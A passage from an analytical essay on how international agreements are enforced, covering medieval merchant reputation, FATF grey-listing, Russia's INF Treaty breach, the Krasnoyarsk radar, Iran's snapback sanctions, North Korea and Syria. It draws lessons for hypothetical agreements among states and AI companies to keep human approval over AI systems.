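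Greif also points out that about 15% of the letters' content concerns how other traders behaved. In his sample only 2% of agents were Muslim, although Jews and Muslims cooperated widely in other business. In Genoa, where he thinks merchants relied more on courts, outsiders sent or carried at least 18% of the money that went abroad through agents.

Greif's reading of the five cases seems more convincing, partly because he checks the translations against the original wording. But five cases are not many, and we cannot tell from the letters how many cheats kept their clients. The two sides also agree on more than the tone of their dispute suggests. Edwards and Ogilvie accept that a network of trusted associates helped to enforce agreements, and Greif accepts that the Maghribis used courts, which he says helped by making dishonesty public.

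### How the Financial Action Task Force lists a country

The Financial Action Task Force is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. It cannot fine a government or a bank. Its assessors, or those of its regional partner bodies, grade a country's laws and how well they work. In the assessment round that began in 2013, low marks on six of the eleven measures of effectiveness were enough to put a country under review, and the country then normally had a year to improve.

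A country that goes on the "grey list" of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) commits to an action plan with deadlines, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). To get off the list, it must complete the plan and pass an on-site visit. Monaco had been on the list since June 2024, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026), and came off on 30 October 2026 with Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The "blacklist" is for more serious failures and contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The task force asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea but only to apply extra checks to Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

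Most of the cost of being listed comes from banks. A bank in a small country usually needs an account at a large foreign bank to make payments in dollars. The large bank must assess the risk of offering that account, including the quality of the other country's controls, and its regulator may fine it for a mistake. Grey-listing does not oblige American banks to run extra checks on every customer with a link to the country, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). But closing an account that earns little may be cheaper than doing the paperwork.

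The task force has around forty members, but it and its regional partners assess almost every country. A country can therefore be listed without having joined, and its banks will face much the same suspicion. In the example from the first section, Westland could not avoid such a list by refusing to sign anything.

### What listing costs, and whether countries comply

Estimates of the cost vary a lot. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), written for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that grey-listing cuts a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of its GDP on average. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used records from the SWIFT payments network and found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, with no change in the number they sent and little sign of an effect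 on trade.

The two studies measure different things, so both could be right. I trust the larger figure less because it depends on an estimate of how much capital a country would have attracted without being listed. Countries are often listed when they already have other problems that deter investors, such as a conflict or a weak government.

*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) found that listed countries were more likely to make terrorist financing a crime in line with the Financial Action Task Force's standard, and attributes much of this to pressure from banks and investors. Passing a law is easier than enforcing it, though. The task force's president said in October 2026 that 84% of the outcomes assessed in the world's least developed countries had been rated low for effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes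 Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Many of these governments probably lack money and trained investigators, which losing foreign banks will not provide.

Iran and North Korea have stayed on the blacklist for years, but state sanctions had already cut them off from most foreign banks, so blacklisting could add little. The task force suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but has not blacklisted the country, although Ukraine has asked it to. This is probably partly because several members trade heavily with Russia.

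### Would third parties punish a major AI power?

Suppose a neutral body announces that Southland's air-defence batteries now fire without human approval, and everyone believes it. Would Southland's trading partners react as the merchants in the model do?

Not every buyer would have to refuse. In the earlier example, Southland gained only 1 by cheating when Northland responded weakly, and Southland's electronics exports were worth 5. When detection is certain, buyers of just over a fifth of those exports could make cheating unprofitable by refusing to buy. The United States and China also have many possible third parties, since both trade with almost every country.

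The harder problem is getting third countries to refuse to trade with a violator. A merchant at a fair can turn away a cheat and deal with the next person, but for many countries the largest trading partner is China or the United States, and there is no replacement of that size.

Third parties would also lack the selfish reason that makes merchant courts and financial blacklists work. A merchant who hears of an unpaid judgment learns that the debtor may cheat him too. A bank has reason to avoid a country with weak controls because dirty money could end up in its own accounts. But a foreign furniture shop learns nothing from Southland's autonomous batteries about whether Southland's factories will deliver its chairs on time. If the shop stops buying, it loses a supplier while Northland gets most of the benefit, so it will probably leave the boycott to others.

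Airlines whose planes pass within range of the batteries are an exception, since they have a very good reason to avoid Southland's airspace and their insurers may insist on it. Northland could also give foreign firms a reason to avoid Southland by penalising those that trade with it, but that would be an ordinary state sanction and would depend on Northland's power over those firms.

Third parties also need a clear record. The medieval judge in the model can answer yes or no when asked whether a trader has an unpaid judgment. Nobody could give such an answer about the Shenzhen understanding, which has no published text. A treaty with a precise definition would solve this if the powers let an outside body publish its findings. The task force has assessed the United States and plans to publish the report in December 2026, so a great power will sometimes accept a public assessment, but that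 is a much smaller concession than accepting a place on a blacklist.

Refusing to deal with a cheater also works only if the cheater needs those who refuse. Both powers have huge home markets and build most of their own weapons. They depend on foreigners mainly for particular goods, such as the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. Only a few companies supply these, so few would have to refuse, but the cheater would also have few to win over. China already faces tight restrictions on both the chips and the machines, which leaves less to threaten it with.

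### AI companies with many customers

Prospects are better for companies, at least for some promises. Suppose six rival AI companies promise that a person will approve every change their AI systems make to the software protecting customers' data, and an auditor finds that one of them has secretly stopped doing this. Its customers have reason to worry about their own data, and the company needs their money. Many of them could switch to a rival within weeks, provided that some rival has kept its promise and sells a product that is nearly as good.

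Agreements to restrain delegation to AI could borrow the rule that traders must ask before they can complain. An insurer could refuse to cover a business's losses from a supplier's AI unless the business had checked the auditor's public register before buying. The business would then check to protect itself, and a supplier with a recorded breach would lose sales until it compensated its customers and restored human approval. How customers and investors have reacted to real broken promises is a separate question that depends on the companies' own record.

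Third parties' refusal to do business would work much less well for enforcing a promise to keep people in charge of developing new AI systems. If a company breaks that promise and its research speeds up, its customers may get a better product sooner. Most of the danger would fall on people outside the deal, who have no purchases to withhold.

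## The 1987 missile treaty and answering a breach in kind

If outsiders have no reason to punish a cheater, the injured side has to do it alone, and the simplest way is to drop its own restraint. The United States did this over Russia's breach of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, but only four and a half years after publicly accusing Russia. Russia still had the forbidden missile when the treaty ended.

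Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty in December 1987. It banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 of them. Missiles launched from ships and aircraft stayed legal. Inspectors checked sites in both countries until May 2001, when the treaty's inspection rights ran out.

### A missile tested in two halves

The treaty let either side test a sea- or air-launched missile from a fixed launcher on land. Daniel Coats told reporters in November 2018 that Russia had used this rule as cover (*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*). He said Russia flew a missile called the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test looked legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a missile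 that could fly a forbidden distance from a mobile launcher on land.

Most of the dates below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, a background report for the US Congress. It relies on press reports for several of the early dates, though they are consistent with Coats's account.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | Russia probably starts developing the missile in secret |
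| 2008 | US intelligence notices the first tests |
| Late 2011 | The Obama administration tells Congress of its concerns |
| May 2013 | US officials raise the matter privately with Russia |
| January 2014 | US officials brief NATO allies |
| July 2014 | The State Department publicly accuses Russia |
| December 2016 | Russia deploys the missile |
| 4 December 2018 | NATO foreign ministers endorse the finding |
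| 2 February 2019 | Both countries suspend the treaty, and the US gives notice of withdrawal |
| 2 August 2019 | The treaty ends |

Two senators asked in 2014 whether the Obama administration had kept quiet about the tests to avoid endangering New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, while the Senate was debating it. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's senior arms-control official, gave a different reason in 2015. She said US intelligence had seen the tests in 2008 but learned only later in the series that the missile was ground-launched. Her explanation is plausible, at least for the first few years, because of the way Russia split the tests.

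### Why the accusation cost Russia little

For more than three years the State Department accused Russia of breaching the treaty without publicly naming the missile. Officials told Ryan (*After the INF Treaty*, 2017) that they were protecting the sources and methods behind the evidence. Coats thought Russia kept asking for more information partly to find out how the United States had detected the breach.

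Stephen Rademaker borrowed Iklé's question, "After Detection—What?", as the title of his testimony to a House subcommittee in July 2014. He began by admitting that he had not seen the classified information about the tests. Thomas Moore, a former Republican aide on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wrote in War on the Rocks' *How to Respond to Russian Violations of the INF Treaty* that without treaty inspections, the United States could state that Russia had cheated but had no evidence it could safely share. Either government could have published an inspector's report without exposing a spy.

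Russia denied breaching the treaty. After the United States published the missile's Russian name in late 2017, Russia admitted that the 9M729 existed but said that it had flown less than 480 kilometres when fired to its maximum range. In January 2019 it showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and journalists. American and NATO officials stayed away, pointing out that seeing the canister would not show how far the missile could fly.

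Russia also accused the United States of three violations. The first two concerned armed drones and the rockets that the US military used as targets in missile-defence tests. The third, and the hardest to dismiss, concerned the launchers at an American missile-defence site in Romania, which are similar to those the US Navy uses to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from its ships. American officials replied that the land version lacked the software and equipment to fire Tomahawks.

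The Congressional Research Service thought that the treaty's definitions favoured the American side, but that Russia would be hard to convince because the difference might not be visible. Ryan went further, suggesting that the United States had come so close to a violation that the gap might be negligible. Moore asked why Russia had never taken its complaints to the Special Verification Commission, the treaty's forum for disputes. The question is fair, although the United States did not call a meeting there either until late 2016.

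NATO's members took almost five years to endorse the finding after their first briefing. As late as October 2018 the alliance's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said only that a violation was the "most plausible assessment". Two months later the foreign ministers concluded, in the *NATO Foreign Ministers' statement* published by the UK government, that the missile violated the treaty. By then Russia had deployed several battalions of the missile.

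Meanwhile Russia faced few consequences. The White House (2019) counted more than 30 meetings over nearly six years. In December 2015 Gottemoeller told Congress that exposure was keeping Russia from deploying the missile, because deployment would confirm to the world that it was cheating. Russia deployed the missile a year later. At the same hearing a Pentagon official, Brian McKeon, said that the United States was making military investments "irrespective of Russia's decisions to return to compliance". The Congressional Research Service observed that this could remove the incentive to comply.

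### The options in 2014

Russia had not yet deployed the missile when the public debate about a response began, so there was still time to keep it from gaining by the violation. Even some critics of Obama's policy opposed withdrawing from the treaty. Rademaker (2014), in *Russian Violations of the INF Treaty*, warned against a reaction that Russia would see "as a reward rather than as a punishment". He argued that Russia clearly wanted to leave, so it alone should bear the political consequences of ending the treaty. Moore also opposed cancelling the treaty at that point, because only Russia had a banned missile ready to use. Acton (2014), in *How to Respond to Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, added that the United States did not need such missiles on land, since it already had similar ones on ships and aircraft.

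Others wanted the United States to build the same kind of missile. In July 2014, bills in both houses of Congress called for research into one, which the treaty allowed as long as nobody tested or produced it. Supporters had a good precedent from 1979, when NATO answered new Soviet SS-20 missiles by planning to deploy American ones in Western Europe while offering to negotiate. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks when the American missiles arrived in late 1983, came back in March 1985 and accepted a complete ban two years later. Moore complained that people who wanted Obama to "act like Reagan" had forgotten this part of Reagan's record.

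An American missile would also need a host country. In October 1983, nearly three million people across Europe protested against the earlier deployment, and several host governments almost refused to go ahead. Acton objected that a new American missile would give Russia an excuse to leave the treaty.

Acton preferred defence. The United States was developing tethered airships with radars that could spot cruise missiles. He suggested giving Russia about six months to correct its breach and, if it did not, testing the airships in Eastern Europe. If Russia then deployed the missiles, the airships could stay there permanently, alongside more interceptors. This would have reduced what Russia gained by cheating without releasing it from the treaty. But the airships were unproven, and the House of Representatives wanted to cut their funding. Coats later described Russia's missiles as relatively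 cheap, so Russia might have overwhelmed a modest defence by building more.

The last option was pressure in other areas. Some analysts proposed suspending New START, but Acton thought this self-defeating because Russia could respond by stopping inspections. He argued that the United States needed those inspections more, since Russian analysts could learn about American forces from the newspapers. In December 2017, a year after the missile was deployed, the Trump administration announced economic measures against organisations involved in making it. Russia was already under sanctions over Ukraine, so the new measures probably added little.

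### When a response in kind deters

In October 2018 Donald Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from the treaty, citing both Russia's breach and China's absence from it. NATO's members backed the US suspension that followed and gave Russia a last chance to destroy the missiles, according to NATO's *Statement on Russia's failure to comply* (2019). Russia also suspended the treaty, and six months later it was free to build any number of the missiles.

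A response in kind ends the agreement that the injured side wanted to keep. Like Iklé's restorative measures, it also deters only a cheater that values its rival's restraint. Russia does not seem to have valued American restraint enough to give up its own missiles. In 2007 its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told his American counterpart that Russia wanted to leave the treaty so that it could deploy missiles to counter Iran, Pakistan and China, none of which was a member. That year Russia proposed opening the treaty to every country with such missiles, and the United States supported the idea, but no other country joined.

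Russia apparently most wanted a treaty that only the United States obeyed. Coats believed that Russia aimed to keep the United States constrained while it quietly built its own force. Losing that arrangement hurt Russia somewhat, but it still had its missiles and no longer had to hide them. In the notation of the first section, R was above C, so even certain detection could not have deterred Russia.

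Russia could have withdrawn lawfully with six months' notice. Acton thought it held back because withdrawing would do it serious diplomatic harm. Michael Krepon, a veteran American arms-control analyst, suggested in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) that Trump's decision to withdraw helped spread the blame.

The American response could have hurt Russia more. In the 1980s, American missiles in Europe could have struck Moscow within minutes, which may be why Soviet leaders agreed to a ban. When US officials talked about new land-based missiles in June 2015, the Kremlin paid attention. But in June 2019 NATO's defence ministers confirmed that they did not intend to deploy new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. The Pentagon planned to test a cruise missile without a nuclear warhead that August and thought it might be ready to deploy 18 months later, more than four years after Russia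 deployed its own.

Agreements on delegation would have the same weakness. Suppose Southland lets its air-defence batteries fire without human approval because it fears Westland, and Northland responds by automating its own. If Southland's aircraft seldom fly near Northland, Southland loses almost nothing, while Northland gives up its own protection against mistaken shots. The response would worry Southland much more if its airliners crossed Northland every day. A threat to restart AI development after a pause would likewise deter only a cheater that valued the pause.

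### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Soviet Union did give up a forbidden installation in an earlier case. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, each side could build large early-warning radars only along its borders, facing outwards, because a radar deep inside the country could help guide interceptors. In 1983 the United States detected such a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and facing across some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory.

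Soviet planners chose the radar's site mainly to save money, according to two former Soviet experts whom Krepon quotes. A legal site further north would have meant building in brutal weather with no infrastructure, so they built inland and claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space. The National Institute for Public Policy found that the likelihood of detection did not deter them, because they expected the American response to be acceptable.

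Washington declared the radar a violation in January 1984, and for years Moscow denied it. The Soviet Union stopped construction in October 1987. The following July it offered to dismantle the radar if the United States promised to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. The U.S. government replied in August, in its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), that there could be no new agreement on long-range nuclear weapons or on defence and space while the radar stood. It added that it would consider declaring a material breach, which could have opened the way to leaving the ABM Treaty.

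Both threats concerned things that Soviet leaders wanted. Krepon says that Gorbachev needed a treaty cutting long-range weapons. Gorbachev also had reason to keep the ABM Treaty alive, because Reagan wanted to build missile defences under his Strategic Defense Initiative. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* noted that the radar had strengthened the American case for building them. The best evidence that Moscow valued American restraint is that it asked for this in exchange for giving up the radar. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, repeated the offer to his American counterpart in September 1988, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

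American officials looked for a smaller concession to offer in return. Nitze and Timbie, in *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a secret memorandum from the same month, suggested a statement expressing satisfaction with the ABM Treaty but no commitment to it. In the end, Gorbachev promised in September 1989 to remove the radar without conditions. Shevardnadze admitted the violation to the Soviet parliament on 23 October. He said dismantling the radar would save the ABM Treaty and open the way to an agreement on strategic arms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). Dismantling had begun by May 1990, as the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported.

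The reasons Shevardnadze gave closely match the American threats, so the pressure probably mattered a good deal. But the United States had complained for six years before it got this result, and it had not always delayed new treaties over Soviet violations. Reagan signed the INF Treaty while the radar was still standing, and in 1988 his administration opposed a senator's attempt to delay that treaty until the Soviet Union complied with its other arms agreements.

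The change of leadership in Moscow also helped. The National Institute for Public Policy thinks the Soviet Union might have resisted longer without Gorbachev. The radar was also fairly easy to give up, since the Soviet Union had never finished it or put it into operation. Even so, Shevardnadze mentioned complaints, apparently from the military, that Soviet interests were being forgotten. Moscow most likely gave up the radar because American pressure provided Gorbachev, who already wanted better relations, with a strong argument against his generals.

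The Institute also concludes that compliance is easier to enforce when only two countries are involved, because America's allies doubted that the radar was a serious violation. But the INF Treaty was also a two-sided agreement in practice, and it still collapsed. The United States could apply pressure over Krasnoyarsk without its allies, by refusing to sign a treaty, but to threaten Russia with new land-based missiles in Europe it needed allies willing to host them. It also seems to have had no treaty to offer after 2014 that Russia wanted as badly as Gorbachev had wanted that one.

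### If nobody had disputed the findings

If a neutral body had published a finding on the 9M729 in July 2014 that everyone accepted, including Russia, NATO's members would have had no reason to wait until 2018 to endorse it. Russia could not have argued about the missile's range, and the same body could have settled Russia's complaints about the launchers in Romania. The allies would have had more than two years before the deployment to agree on sanctions or better defences.

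Those measures might have been enough to make Russia shelve the missile, since it had for years avoided the diplomatic damage of withdrawing. But Russia would still have wanted missiles to counter China, and it could have left the treaty on six months' notice. An earlier and more open Russian withdrawal seems at least as likely. Rademaker would have preferred that outcome, because Russia alone would have taken the blame.

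An undisputed finding about Krasnoyarsk would have changed less outside the Soviet Union. Prominent American supporters of arms control, including the former defence secretary Robert McNamara, already rejected the Soviet claim that the site was for space tracking. The finding might have mattered more in Moscow, where Shevardnadze said the leadership had needed time to learn "the whole truth" and implied that the military had misled it. If Gorbachev had trusted such a finding when he took power in 1985, he might have settled the matter sooner. He would still have had to overrule the military, and the prospect of losing a treaty on long-range weapons gave him a reason to do so.

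## Iran's nuclear safeguards, sanctions and force

The United States had to judge Soviet and Russian breaches itself and find its own way to punish them. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, international bodies do both. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material under "safeguards" agreements. If the agency's board of 35 countries finds that a member has broken its safeguards agreement, it can report that member to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions that every state must apply. A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it.

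Iran's case has reached the Security Council by this route twice, in 2006 and 2026. In between, the United States imposed sanctions on Iran while inspectors were reporting that it was complying, and Israel and the United States later bombed its nuclear sites.

### From the first findings to sanctions

An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). The next year inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium at Natanz, where Iran was building an enrichment plant. The plant's centrifuges were designed to raise the share of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, which must reach a few per cent for most power reactors and about 90% for weapons. Iran said the traces had arrived on imported equipment, and later evidence supported this for most of them. But Iran had failed for years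 to declare uranium imports and experiments, which broke its safeguards agreement whatever the work was for.

Britain, France and Germany tried negotiation first. CNN's *Iran's Nuclear Capabilities Fast Facts* (2026) records that in November 2003 Iran agreed to halt enrichment, and a month later it signed a protocol giving inspectors wider access. In August 2005 Iran restarted an earlier stage of the process and removed the agency's seals from its plant at Isfahan. The board found Iran in non-compliance that September and reported it to the Council in February 2006. By the time the Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, more than four years after the exposure, Iran had started enriching uranium.

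Russia and China voted for all six Council resolutions on the programme between 2006 and 2010, but helped keep the sanctions narrow. The UN measures mainly covered nuclear and missile technology, arms, and the assets of listed people and companies, and did not ban purchases of Iranian oil.

US and EU sanctions did most of the economic damage to Iran. From 2012, foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank risked losing access to the US financial system under American law, and the EU stopped buying Iranian oil. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to little more than 1 million in 2013. In 2015 the US Treasury secretary, Jack Lew, estimated that Iran's economy was 15 to 20% smaller than it would have been on its earlier growth path. The estimate depends on a guess about how fast Iran would otherwise have grown, and Lew's government wanted to show that its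 sanctions had worked.

Meanwhile, Iran's programme grew from a single group of 164 centrifuges enriching uranium in spring 2006 to about 19,000 installed centrifuges by late 2013. Under the 2015 agreement, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran put about two thirds of them into storage and shipped out almost all its enriched uranium. It also promised to enrich to no more than 3.67% for 15 years. American officials estimated that Iran would need a year to produce enough uranium for a bomb, instead of two or three months.

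Sanctions probably did much to bring this about, since Hassan Rouhani won Iran's presidency in 2013 after promising to get them eased. But the United States had also stopped insisting that Iran give up enrichment altogether. The sanctions worked only as part of an exchange, which was reached nine years after the case first came to the Council.

### How snapback reversed the veto

Iran would give up its centrifuges only if the sanctions ended. Western governments feared that if Iran then cheated, Russia or China would veto new sanctions. The negotiators therefore wrote a rule, known as "snapback", under which the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) endorsed the agreement and put the rule into effect. The procedure runs as follows:

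1. A participant that thinks another is breaking the agreement complains to a Joint Commission of all the participants, which has 15 days to settle the matter.
2. Foreign ministers may take another 15 days. A three-member advisory board may give a non-binding opinion in parallel, and the commission then has up to five days to consider it.
3. If the complaint is still unresolved, the participant may notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance".
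4. The Council must vote within 30 days on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
5. Unless that resolution passes, all six old resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

| Result of the vote | Ordinary proposal to impose sanctions | Snapback proposal to keep sanctions lifted |
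|---|---|---|
| Nine or more in favour, no veto | Sanctions begin | Sanctions stay lifted |
| A permanent member votes against | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| Fewer than nine in favour | No sanctions | Sanctions return |

The United States, Britain and France could each veto a proposal to keep sanctions on Iran lifted, so Russia could not stop the sanctions from returning by voting against them. Some Security Council diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto", according to *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme brings attention* (Sievers and Daws, 2020). The American ambassador told the Council in 2015 that her country could start the process of restoring sanctions by itself.

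In the first section, Southland was deterred if the combined chance of detection and response was at least 50%. Suppose Iran is 90% sure that a breach would be detected and thinks there is a 30% chance that Russia and China would both allow new sanctions. The combined chance is 27%. If Iran instead thinks there is a 90% chance that one of the Western powers would restore the old sanctions, the combined chance is 81%.

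The rule had weaknesses. A participant needed only to "believe" that another was in breach, so it could act without any finding by the inspectors. The rule brought back all the old UN sanctions at once, leaving no smaller penalty for a small breach. Iran had said it would treat their return as grounds to stop keeping the agreement, so using the penalty would probably destroy the agreement it was meant to protect. The power to use it expired in October 2025.

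### A penalty without a breach

Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. His administration argued that the limits on Iran's nuclear programme were too weak and that the agreement didn't cover its missiles or its role in regional conflicts. None of these things breached the agreement. As Wasil and colleagues note, IAEA reports showed that Iran was complying, and it continued to comply at first after the withdrawal.

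The sanctions badly hurt Iran even though America's European allies opposed them. European companies left Iran because they could not risk losing the American market. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to perhaps half a million or less by 2020, though estimates vary because Iran hides many shipments. Its economy shrank in 2018 and 2019. Without a coalition, however, the sanctions became less effective. Exports had recovered to around 1.5 million barrels a day by 2024, mostly because Chinese refineries bought the oil.

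In the notation of the first section, complying is worth 6, unpunished cheating 10 and cheating that brings the full penalty 2, so the full penalty is 8. Suppose that American sanctions account for 5 of this and apply whatever Iran does. Complying is then worth only 1, cheating with no further penalty 5 and cheating with the full penalty still 2. Iran does better by cheating even if it is certain to be caught. With these numbers, that is true whenever the sanctions that apply anyway make up more than half of the full penalty.

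Iran waited a year and then began to exceed the limits in stages. It pointed out that the agreement allowed a participant with an unresolved complaint to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". The three European governments (the E3) called its conduct a breach. Both sides largely agreed on how many centrifuges Iran was running, so more accurate inspections would not have settled who had broken the agreement first.

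In January 2020 the E3 began the dispute procedure, but then extended its first deadline indefinitely. Iran's foreign minister warned that Iran might leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty if the E3 took the matter to the Security Council. That August the United States tried to trigger snapback itself. Almost every other member of the Council replied that it had lost the right when it left the nuclear deal, and the Council took no action.

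Iran started enriching to 60% in April 2021, during negotiations over an American return to the 2015 agreement. The E3 blame Iran for the failure of those talks, saying that it refused two proposed packages in 2022 and made demands that went beyond the agreement. Iran had also asked for a guarantee that a later president would not leave again, which Joe Biden could not give. An American offer was therefore worth less to Iran than the same offer had been in 2015.

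### Bombing and the return of UN sanctions

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in non-compliance, because Iran had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. The vote may have made the attack easier to justify but can hardly have caused it, since an operation of that size takes months to prepare.

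In 12 days, and without a vote in the Security Council, the strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants, which sanctions had never done. But they also ended most of the inspections. The agency withdrew its inspectors by late June for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation. Before the strikes, the agency had estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The agency has since said it believes more than 200 kilograms survive at one site (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*), but it cannot check.

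The E3 could still use snapback, but it was about to expire. In July they offered to extend it if Iran resumed negotiations, met its obligations to the agency and addressed their concerns about the uranium stockpile. Iran did not meet these terms to their satisfaction, and on 28 August the E3 notified the Council that they believed Iran was in significant non-performance of its commitments under the 2015 agreement, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers* (2025). The procedure could in principle take as little as 65 days, but more than five and a half years passed between the E3's first complaint and the return of sanctions.

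On 19 September 2025, only China, Russia, Algeria and Pakistan voted to keep the sanctions lifted, while nine members voted against and two abstained (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). A week later, a proposal to extend the relief failed by the same margin. If the nine opponents had proposed new sanctions in the ordinary way, they would have had exactly enough votes, but Russia and China could have vetoed the result. The rule prevented such a veto, as it was designed to.

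The procedure could not make Russia and China apply the sanctions, though. Both joined Iran in calling it "null and void", a claim the E3 (2025) rejected in a letter to the Council. Wasil and colleagues note that each UN member has to enforce Council sanctions through its own laws. A government that regards the sanctions as invalid is unlikely to do so, and China is the main buyer of Iran's oil.

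Earlier that month, Iran had agreed in Cairo with the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, to let inspectors back into undamaged sites. It stopped carrying out the agreement after the sanctions returned, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade*. Some inspections continued, and the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reported that by late February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once since the war, except a power plant under construction.

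A new war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, and its first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Since then inspectors have worked only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. Snapback was no longer available, so Russia and China could again veto any new penalty. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) described Council action as unlikely. Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) quoted Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, who called the effort "an exercise in futility". When Grossi addressed the Council in October, Russia and China voted against adopting the meeting's agenda.

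In November the agency reported that it could not conclude Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The E3 and the United States accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to inspecting the bombed sites. Iran, Russia and China replied that inspections could fully resume only after the attacks and threats ended and Iran had credible guarantees against new ones, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*.

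If Iran wants to keep the option of building a bomb, it has an obvious motive for hiding the uranium. Being at war also gives it a reason it did not have in 2015, because its enemies could use an accurate inspection report to decide where to bomb. Grossi said in October that he had seen no sign of Iran trying to rebuild the damaged sites. The strikes have therefore held back the part of the programme that outsiders can see from above, but they have also caused outsiders to lose track of the uranium, which matters most.

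### North Korea leaves the treaty

Force was a much less attractive response to North Korea. Inspectors who arrived there in 1992 took samples showing that it had separated plutonium, the other main bomb material, more often than it had declared. North Korea refused them access to two waste sites and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board reported it to the Security Council the next month, and the Council asked it to reconsider but imposed no sanctions.

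The Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor complex at Yongbyon in 1994. But North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, and American planners expected a war with enormous casualties, so the United States negotiated instead. North Korea agreed to stay in the treaty and freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors, and the freeze lasted about eight years.

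In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the treaty in January 2003. The board reported the country to the Council again the following month. The Council imposed its first sanctions in October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test, which was too late to keep it from getting the bomb.

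Much harsher sanctions followed in 2016 and 2017, including bans on North Korea's exports of coal and textiles, and China helped enforce them for a time. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's economy shrank by 3.5% in 2017 and 4.1% in 2018. North Korea kept its weapons because by then they protected it against attack, and its leaders had little reason to believe the United States would leave them alone if they disarmed. The coalition behind the sanctions did not last. In March 2024 Russia, which had started buying North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that tracked violations of the sanctions.

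### Syria's chemical weapons and the Russian veto

Russia protected Syria on the Security Council from the beginning. After a sarin attack near Damascus killed many hundreds of people in August 2013, the United States threatened to strike Syrian government forces. Russia brokered a deal to avert the strikes, under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. The Council unanimously endorsed the deal and said it should impose measures if Syria failed to comply.

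The threat of force led to the removal of a large arsenal without military strikes, but chemical attacks resumed, often with chlorine. In 2015 the Council, with Russia's support, created a team to investigate who was responsible. The team concluded that Syrian government forces had carried out three chlorine attacks and, later, that they had used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. It also blamed the Islamic State group for two other attacks, which makes it harder to argue that the team had prejudged the cases.

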